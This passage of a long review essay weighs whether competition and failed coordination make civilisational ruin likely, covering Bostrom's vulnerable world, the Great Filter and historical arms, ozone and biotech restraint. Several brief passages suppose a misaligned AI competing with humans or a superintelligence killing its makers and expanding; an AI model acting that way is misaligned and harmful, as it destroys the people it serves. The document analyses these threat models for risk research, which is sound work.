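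If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its minimum probability is the product of the chances that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones fail. Cappelen and colleagues similarly multiplied the chances that their survival stories fail. Someone who thinks each condition is 50 per cent likely to hold if the earlier ones do not should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or higher. To lower this minimum to 1 per cent, they would have to be about 78 per cent confident in each condition. The calculation leaves out the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

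An evolutionary future need not be bad, since competition helped produce many good things in the world today. Assadi's minimum is therefore not a minimum for ruin. The third condition also helps little against superintelligence, because the danger could begin inside a country's borders.

Technology might make coordination easier. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove their intentions, and that rivals could jointly build machines to enforce treaties. But it can also help cheaters. A 2015 programming contest asked for innocent-looking code that would sabotage an inspection of nuclear warheads, and the winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

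### The lethal reality hypothesis

*The lethal reality hypothesis* makes the most extreme version of the claim that competition overrides caution. It argues that extinction is the default for any civilisation, with or without AI, because actors who spend resources on safety lose ground to competitors who do not. The author warns that the full model could easily be wrong and that frustration may have shaped it.

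The argument begins with a thought experiment. Cthulhu, a sea monster from horror fiction, is asleep in the Pacific. In about 200 years he will wake and destroy humanity. People can stop him if they work together and spend a large but affordable amount. The evidence for the threat is public, and most people accept it. The author thinks humanity would almost certainly fail anyway. A leader who paid for defences would lose power to leaders who spent the money on growth, weapons or popular welfare programmes. A scientist who worked on the monster would publish less than her colleagues. Those who took the threat seriously would lose influence at every level, so the effort would weaken even if it started well.

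Even if many people cared a great deal about the distant future, those who acted on that concern would end up with less power than those who didn't. This argument therefore differs from the claim that people care too little.

Foresight doesn't solve the problem, according to the author. Someone who correctly predicts a great change ten years ahead and starts preparing at once can spend the next nine years falling behind rivals who concentrate on the present. By the time the change comes, those rivals may be making the decisions.

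Dangers could favour caution if they were frequent and mild enough. Infections are common and people usually survive them, so natural selection has favoured bodies that resist disease. But if disasters are too rare, preparing for them looks like a waste, and if one kills everybody, nobody is left to benefit from preparation. Defences against familiar dangers may also fail against new ones. Threats to the whole species therefore mostly lack the kind of feedback that keeps people fed, since hunger hurts long before it kills.

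The author adds that a species that has just started a civilisation is barely intelligent enough to have done so. Human intelligence evolved because it brought immediate advantages, and civilisation began as soon as humans were capable of it. Evolution has had little time since then to improve human brains. So humans gained the power to destroy themselves with about the minimum intelligence needed to acquire it.

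That step is weak because the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation may be more than enough to preserve one, and because writing, science and law have greatly increased what groups can do with the same brains. The author also argues that more intelligence would not help, since careless people would become cleverer too and still beat the cautious ones. If that is right, it hardly matters that humans are near the minimum.

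"Is Ruin the Default Outcome of Advanced AI?" treats self-preservation as the strongest counterargument. Staying alive makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so intelligent agents should come to protect the civilisation they depend on. The paper accepts that this would defeat its hypothesis if enough agents acted on it in time. But acting is still a burden for agents who understand the danger, and any of them can leave that burden to others.

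### How strong is selection against caution?

Selection can do little against caution unless caution reduces growth, military strength or something else that builds up over time. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 3 per cent a year. If defences against the monster cut the other's growth to 2 per cent, its share of their combined output falls from half to about 12 per cent over 200 years. If the defences cut its growth only to 2.9 per cent, its share is still about 45 per cent. If its citizens pay for the defences by consuming a little less, without investing less, its share stays close to half.

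A commenter on the post objected that it assumes near-perfect competition and little foresight or planning. The world lies somewhere between a colony of bacteria, in which each cell fights for itself, and a single authority that can suppress any rival. States have cooperated against long-term threats, for example by phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A world of unrestrained military competition would also have frequent nuclear and biological attacks, so countries that took precautions, such as building bunkers and stocking vaccines, would do better than countries that didn't.

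Caution can have benefits in peacetime too. A country that prepares for pandemics also gets a healthier workforce, and research on one threat can lead to useful products. The commenter pointed out that unrelated aims need not conflict, so one plan may serve both very well. The author asked why anyone would find such a plan. But officials and companies do look for ways to make safety cheaper, because a cheap precaution is easier to defend in a budget.

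Another commenter argued that selection works on groups as well as on individuals, and that tribes whose members put short-term gain above the tribe's survival died out while more cooperative tribes survived. The usual reply is that there are too few civilisations for this to work at a global scale. Societies can learn from the collapse of others without collapsing themselves, but only if those others leave survivors or records, and nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

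Precautions that protect everyone are the hardest to coordinate. A country that pays to deflect an asteroid also saves rivals that paid nothing, so each country has a reason to wait for another to pay. A country may still act alone if it would otherwise be destroyed.

The author, who is Ukrainian, gives the war with Russia as an example. Before the invasion, the author thinks, Ukrainians who wanted to prepare for it had largely lost out to those indifferent to the danger. The country survived because Russia's first attack was incompetent, and the long war then gave Ukrainian society time to reorganise around survival. The example supports the claim about selection against caution, but it also shows how quickly people can change their priorities once a threat is plain and they still have time to act.

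The author conceded that the optimistic objections could easily be right, but argued that a few threats without early feedback would be enough to cause extinction. Extinction would still require those threats to materialise and precautions against them to fail. The post therefore identifies a real obstacle to survival, but does not show that it would nearly always lead to extinction.

Selection against caution is probably more dangerous in an AI race than in ordinary politics. A few months can decide who leads, investors can quickly move their money to a rival, and everyone benefits from keeping AI under control, whoever takes the precautions. But this selection depends on the rules, and a law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would remove most of the disadvantage of being cautious.

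### When agreement cannot help

An agreement can end a competition only if the competitors would prefer the result. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes competition that leaves all sides worse off from competition in which good values are at an inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not separate the two clearly enough.

An arms race is often of the first kind, since both countries might prefer fewer weapons and more money for other things. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent many such losses, partly because technology may make promises easier to trust.

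To illustrate the second kind, he imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse to burn it. Two civilisations of that sort could agree to travel more slowly, but locusts would see no benefit in the agreement, because they want to consume the galaxy.

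Good values often need not be a handicap. An honest company and a greedy one can both invest wisely and differ only in how they spend the profits. Carlsmith discusses this idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. The assumption fails if the winning strategy involves lying or cruelty that good people would refuse, or if they have to protect fragile human bodies and their rivals do not.

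The contest among today's AI developers is mainly of the first kind, because very few people want to lose control of AI and die. An agreement could therefore leave nearly all the developers better off, if they believed in the danger and trusted one another to comply. That would change if a misaligned AI became a competitor, since it might lose nothing from a disaster that killed humans.

Carlsmith's distinctions also offer a partial answer to Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks human workers will be unable to compete with AI in the long run, but human values might still compete. A security guard can protect someone else's children, and AI systems could likewise work for people who no longer work. This depends on people keeping a secure claim on what the systems do and produce, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that claim would last once nobody needed human labour.

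### Do people need to act as one agent?

Groups can sometimes restrain themselves without a central authority. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that users of a shared resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities have found other solutions. Assadi describes one of her cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for their starting places and moved one place along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves.

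Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land in similar ways for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water. Ostrom also studied failures, including Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. Her findings refute the claim that shared resources always need a state or private owners, but they do not show that users will usually manage those resources without either.

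Alanya's rules worked partly because a fisher who took somebody else's place harmed a particular person, who would notice and had good reason to object. Frontier AI developers are also fairly few, and a company that had slowed down would want to know if a rival was cheating. But a training run is much easier to hide than a boat, and newcomers may become able to compete. A fishing community can also recover from a bad season and improve its rules, whereas if a rule failed to stop a dangerous superintelligence, there might be no chance to fix the rule.

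A world government could impose restraint directly, but it could also become the permanent tyranny that Bostrom warned of. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to offer its subjects a better example or to punish it for stagnating. If humans ran such a state, it would not count as ruin as defined here, because some people would still control the future, though everyone else might have lost their freedom for good. AI might make the state more dangerous, because it could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has limited earlier tyrannies. If the rulers then lost control of that AI, the outcome would count as ruin.

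Perfect coherence would not guarantee safety either. A united humanity could misjudge the danger and decide to build superintelligence, and no independent government would be left to object. A body that only monitored AI chips and stopped dangerous training would need far less power than a world government, so it would carry less of this risk. But it would still need enough power to overrule a strong state or company that wanted to go ahead.

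Control over the future also comes in degrees. Some writers use the term "choice transition" for a change after which deliberate decisions, made with enough foresight, determine which forces shape the world. People today have some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some ability to cooperate. They used these to eradicate smallpox, but much of the modern world came from markets, rivalries and accidents that nobody planned. Groups with different aims could make the transition together if they foresaw the outcomes they all wanted to avoid and agreed to prevent them. AI could help by improving forecasts and making treaties easier to negotiate, or it could intensify competition so much that any group that planned ahead would fall behind.

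The three governments' votes in the voting example can cycle among a ban, licensing and no limits. But if all three rank ruin below every other outcome, it will lose a vote against any alternative. A group therefore doesn't need coherent aims to reject a disaster that all its members recognise. However, governments vote on policies rather than outcomes. If they disagree about how dangerous AI is, as the members of the safety board did, a majority may reject a pause even though they all want to avoid ruin.

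## Whether technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) develops a careful version of the general claim that technological species tend to bring disaster on themselves, with or without AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

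His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He imagines that physicists had instead discovered that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and some of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have done it.

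### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing:** states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
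- **Limited global governance:** the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations:** many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Default" here refers to the way the world is currently organised, rather than to an outcome. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive such devastation with its future intact, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever led to ruin.

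Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have something to gain from a hugely destructive act | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
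| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C |

A Type 0 disaster is by definition not a coordination failure, because those involved would have gone ahead even if they had all decided together. But accidents and rivalry can combine. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 their successors calculated that a new bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom imagines that the earlier scientists had instead found a 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth, and would have needed ten years to settle the matter. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

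He counts that case as Type 2a because rivalry gives the leaders a reason to take the risk. He adds that a race to superintelligence could likewise force a leading developer to either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone less careful.

### Four ways out

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing and much stronger global governance. He rejects a halt to all invention, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A more modest option is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

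Changing motives could help if only a few governments hold the dangerous technology, but it would do little against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require. If the number required could be anything from one to a thousand, with each tenfold step equally likely, halving the number of willing people makes a difference in only about a tenth of cases, or about a twentieth if the range runs from one to a million.

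Bostrom therefore considers extreme policing to deal with Type 1 problems. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would respond. But surveillance of citizens would not solve a Type 2a problem, in which states are the danger. It might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' power to tax and conscript their people. The relevant remedy for an AI race between states is global governance strong enough to enforce joint restraint.

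Both remedies carry a risk of tyranny. Even if a government built the surveillance system and kept it switched off, a later government could use it against its own people, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government would be a single point of failure, and could become the permanent tyranny he had warned of in 2004. He suggests safeguards, such as a system that works only with the consent of several independent bodies, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat may be a mistake, because these systems take years to build and instructions for mass destruction could spread within days.

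If permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation, a remedy that raises the risk of tyranny by five percentage points is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of devastation by more than five. Nobody can estimate either change well. Narrower measures are easier to justify. For example, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one.

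### Is there a black ball?

No known technology fits the definition. European ships and weapons devastated the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group of ordinary people do catastrophic damage. Nielsen knows of none today but expects people to discover some if research continues under present institutions, and thinks superintelligence would speed this up. He points out that before modern physics, nobody would have believed that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. Nielsen, who trained as a physicist,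 admits that his expectation rests on intuition and suspects that economists are less likely than physicists to share it. The history of the bomb shows that discoveries can be unexpectedly destructive, but it is weak evidence that a future discovery would by default destroy the civilisation that made it.

Defences may also keep pace. Nielsen notes that a disease that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and that a missile shield has a different effect if a country builds it before its rivals have missiles. So how dangerous a technology is depends partly on which technologies came before it. Superintelligence would likewise be much less dangerous if researchers had already solved alignment. But some technologies might defeat any defence, and one would be enough to make the hypothesis true.

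### The arithmetic of survival

Small risks can also add up without any single fatal invention. *The lethal reality hypothesis* gives the example of a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 10,000 years (*n* = 100). Any constant risk eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero.

The result is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that. The chance of surviving for ever is then

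0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which comes to about 81 per cent.

| Risk of extinction | Survives 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |

In the last row, the risk in each century is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century. A civilisation can survive for ever only if the risks in all future centuries add up to a finite total. In the second row they add up to 20 per cent, but in the last row they fall towards zero too slowly, so the total grows without limit.

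The general claim therefore depends on whether risk falls, and how fast. Commenters on the post suggested several reasons it might. A competent world authority could suppress new dangers, a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few surprises, and a richer one could buy more safety with the same share of its income. The post's reply is that selection against caution will keep people from spending that share. The arithmetic can't settle this. It also applies to dangers unrelated to competition, since a constant risk of asteroid strikes would eventually kill a perfectly united species.

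How risk changes over time also affects the value of preventing a disaster. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overestimate the value of reducing existential risk if they focus on cumulative risk rather than the risk in each period. If the risk is 1 per cent a century and people eliminate it for one century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises only from 36.6 to 37.0 per cent. Getting safely through the development of superintelligence would be worth much more if it also lowered the risk in later centuries.

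### An error about volatility

*The lethal reality hypothesis* also uses mathematics to argue that a civilisation without strong corrective mechanisms is doomed. It treats a civilisation's health as a quantity multiplied by random shocks, like the value of an investment. Such a quantity can shrink on a typical path even if the average across many paths grows. If it is equally likely to rise by 50 per cent or fall by 40 per cent each year, the average grows by 5 per cent a year. But a rise and a fall together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical path loses a tenth of its value every two years.

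That much is right, but the post gets the formula wrong. It gives the growth rate of a single path as μ − ½σ², where μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the logarithmic returns (the logarithms of the factors by which the quantity changes each year). The formula is correct only if μ is instead the growth rate of the average across many paths. The mean logarithmic return is already the long-run growth rate of a single path, so the post subtracts the effect of volatility twice.

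If the logarithmic returns have a mean of 2 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, then ½σ² is 4.5 per cent. A typical path grows at 2 per cent, and the average across paths grows at 6.5 per cent. The post's version of the formula gives −2.5 per cent and wrongly predicts collapse.

The post also argues that if extreme shocks are common enough, the measured variance keeps rising and eventually outweighs any growth. But as long as the logarithmic returns have a finite mean, the long-run growth rate equals that mean, however large the variance. A single extreme shock could still push a civilisation below the level from which it can recover, though this need not be certain to happen. In the example above, with normally distributed shocks, the chance of ever falling to a tenth of the starting level is about 36 per cent.

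The author concedes that the argument, taken at face value, would imply that every organism and species is doomed too. Correcting the formula removes the support for the claim that collapse is inevitable, but does not affect the argument about selection against caution.

### The Great Filter

If civilisations nearly always destroyed themselves, that could explain why astronomers have found no sign of others. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the stars. They include a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple and then complex cells, tool-using animals with large brains, humanity's present stage and, last, the colonisation of space. As far as anyone can see, none of the billion trillion or so stars in the observable universe has produced a civilisation that completed all nine, so at least one step must be extraordinarily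 improbable. Hanson, an economist, calls this barrier the Great Filter.

A few colonists from one civilisation would be enough to start an expansion, so it doesn't help much to suppose that aliens prefer to stay at home. The colonists who reproduced and travelled fastest would come to outnumber the rest, and a million years is a short time in the history of a galaxy.

If the improbable steps lie in the past, humanity has already been lucky, but if the past steps were easy, the barrier probably lies ahead. Hanson therefore thinks that evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news, since it would suggest that the past steps were easy.

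The time evolution took on Earth is little evidence of how hard the past steps were. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the fourth and fifth each take about 0.24 hours, although the fifth is ten times as hard. Similarly, we exist only because evolution completed every step in time, so the hard steps would have taken similar lengths of time even if one of them was nearly impossible.

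*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the silence may reflect the low odds of surviving for long in a dangerous universe, rather than a single barrier. But self-destruction can explain the silence only if it has almost no exceptions. If a galaxy produced 10,000 civilisations and 99 per cent destroyed themselves, 100 would be left.

### How surprising is an empty sky?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the silence needs no such explanation. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anyone knows about some of them.

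A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the whole product tiny.

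Sandberg and colleagues, using their own estimates of scientific uncertainty, put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent, and alone in the observable universe at 38 per cent, before accounting for the failure to detect other civilisations. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low figures are based on searches for signals from nearby stars, which rule out very little, and the high figures on the apparent absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

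The failure to detect alien civilisations should lower estimates most for the factors that are least understood. By these estimates, uncertainty about how often life begins spans at least 200 orders of magnitude, compared with about eight for how long civilisations last. Depending on the type of evidence, the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime falls by about half at most.

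Suppose someone thinks it 40 per cent likely that life is extremely rare, 58 per cent likely that civilisations are common and many survive, and 2 per cent likely that they are common but nearly all destroy themselves. An empty sky rules out the second possibility. The chance that life is extremely rare rises to about 95 per cent, and the chance that civilisations are common but nearly all destroy themselves rises only to about 5 per cent. Someone who had started with 2 per cent for each of the two remaining possibilities would end up with 50 per cent for each.

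We can therefore infer little about humanity's future from the silence unless there is good reason to think that the past steps were easy. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about those steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding nearby life that began independently might narrow it considerably.

### AI as the filter

Garrett (2024), an astronomer, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI destroys most civilisations before they can settle other planets. AI weapons might escalate a war further than anyone intended, or a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus. Garrett expects this to happen within 100 to 200 years of a civilisation becoming detectable. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation,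 the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is about a hundredth of their average lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years therefore gives one or two, which is consistent with searches having found none so far.

But the searches don't test whether AI is the cause. Garrett notes that biologists often assume a much lower chance that life and intelligence arise. If those factors multiply to one in a hundred million instead of one in ten, the galaxy would probably have no civilisations at any given time, even if each one lasted a million years.

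Another objection is that an AI which destroyed its makers could spread through the galaxy. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. *The lethal reality hypothesis* concludes that superintelligence cannot be the filter, because one would already have conquered the universe around us. MIRI's reasoning also implies that a superintelligence that had taken over one planet would have reason to go on to others, since nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources. Anyone who accepts that reasoning cannot also treat the silence as a sign that AI has destroyed many civilisations.

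AI could still be the filter if it usually caused a war that destroyed the machines too, or if machines had no wish to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) casts doubt on the second possibility, because goals such as preserving life or knowledge give an AI reasons to send out probes. These could be too quiet for astronomers to detect, so a galaxy with some machines in it might look empty. But each of these explanations would have to hold for almost every civilisation. If civilisations are rare, the silence should not reassure us about AI either, because there would have been hardly any chances for an AI to take over and be seen.

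### What past survival shows

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that humanity's survival so far is biased evidence about the size of the dangers. Nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that killed everyone, so people who estimate such risks from the historical record will underestimate them. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

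Suppose supervolcanoes erupt at an average rate of ten per 100 generations, and one eruption in ten ends life on the planet. Planets that still have people after 100 generations will have had about nine eruptions on average, because planets with more eruptions were more likely to have died out. Survivors who estimate the eruption rate from their planet's record will therefore tend to underestimate it.

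Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this effect but argues that another one cancels it. Surviving for 100 generations is evidence of a low rate, since a planet with ten eruptions per 100 generations has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long and one with twenty has a 13 per cent chance. The chance of seeing *k* eruptions, none of them fatal, is the ordinary chance of *k* eruptions multiplied by 0.9ᵏ, the chance of surviving them all. That second factor doesn't depend on the true rate, so it doesn't affect the estimate. People who count ten eruptions in 100 generations should conclude that the rate is about ten. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also defends simple estimates from the record, though its author thought there was a high chance of having missed something.

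The disagreement is sharpest when every eruption is fatal, because survivors will then always find a record with no eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues say that people in this position should have no confidence in estimates based on history. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on the diet learns nothing about it from their age. But one who picks ten people at random when they are young, and finds that they all live to 100, has good evidence that the diet is healthy. Thomas thinks long survival is likewise evidence about the danger, because it was not guaranteed. That seems right for estimating the risk to Earth, since a lower risk makes it more likely that Earth still has people on it.

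Even without an anthropic shadow, a short record rules out only high risks. If the chance of a global nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had a 45 per cent chance, so eighty years without one is compatible with a risk high enough to make one likely within the next century. Nuclear near misses add evidence that a count of wars leaves out. The record contains no superintelligence, so it offers little direct evidence about the danger of building one.

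## How often humanity has restrained dangerous technology

Earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technology have a mixed record. If rivals cannot hold back together, as premise 3 implies, we would expect most of these attempts to have failed. The best-known cases differ in what the parties gave up, how easily they could cheat, and whether anyone would have noticed.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

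In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required nearly everyone to stop. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and rich members helped poor ones pay for the change.

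Giving up CFCs required little sacrifice, since a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply and could sell the substitutes. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States joined the Montreal Protocol because it expected the benefits to far exceed the costs, and that it would have gained even by acting alone. Restraint therefore benefited the United States whatever its rivals did, so its support for the treaty is weak evidence about whether countries can escape a prisoner's dilemma.

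Some factories did cheat. From about 2013, eastern China emitted an extra 7,000 tons a year of the banned gas CFC-11, according to the science magazine Eos. Scientists first reported the unexplained rise in 2018, then traced it by combining readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the gas spreads through the air. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 the region's emissions were back to their earlier level. The cheating lasted about five years but probably did not substantially delay the ozone layer's recovery.

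More harm may come from the protocol's exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the usual figure at 3.6 per cent and calculate that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. According to IISD, a think tank, members of the protocol also disagreed at their 2025 meeting about gaps between the emissions that scientists measure and those that countries report.

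Even so, the protocol is working. The World Meteorological Organization, in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. But a scientist quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

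### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear states would work towards disarmament. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they gave up less than it might seem. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear plants, and the factories that make bomb material are large and hard to hide.

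Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s despite having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, estimates that states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine of those programmes led to today's arsenals, states abandoned roughly three-quarters.

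Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been near misses. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine near Cuba that was out of contact with Moscow. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the system.

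Agreements between the two largest nuclear powers helped cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without any binding limit on their arsenals for the first time in decades.

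### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of germ weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, giving up little military power because it had nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspectors, and any state with a pharmaceutical industry could cheat, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in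 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the attempt collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

The Biological Weapons Convention restrained states that saw little use for germ weapons anyway, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them. Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it was complying.

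### Restraint among scientists

Biologists have sometimes paused risky research before any government told them to. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create new diseases. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The scientists gave up some months of work. Any well-equipped laboratory could have cheated, but the field was small, and anyone who cheated could hardly have published the results. No disaster followed, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up.

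Restraint on human reproduction has lasted longer. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Restraint on editing the genes of embryos has been less complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. He had avoided proper oversight, and the world found out largely because he wanted credit. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue such techniques, even though they could gain a competitive advantage and have no explicit agreement against doing so. But any advantage would take a generation, and most parents who want a healthy child have safer options, such as embryo screening.

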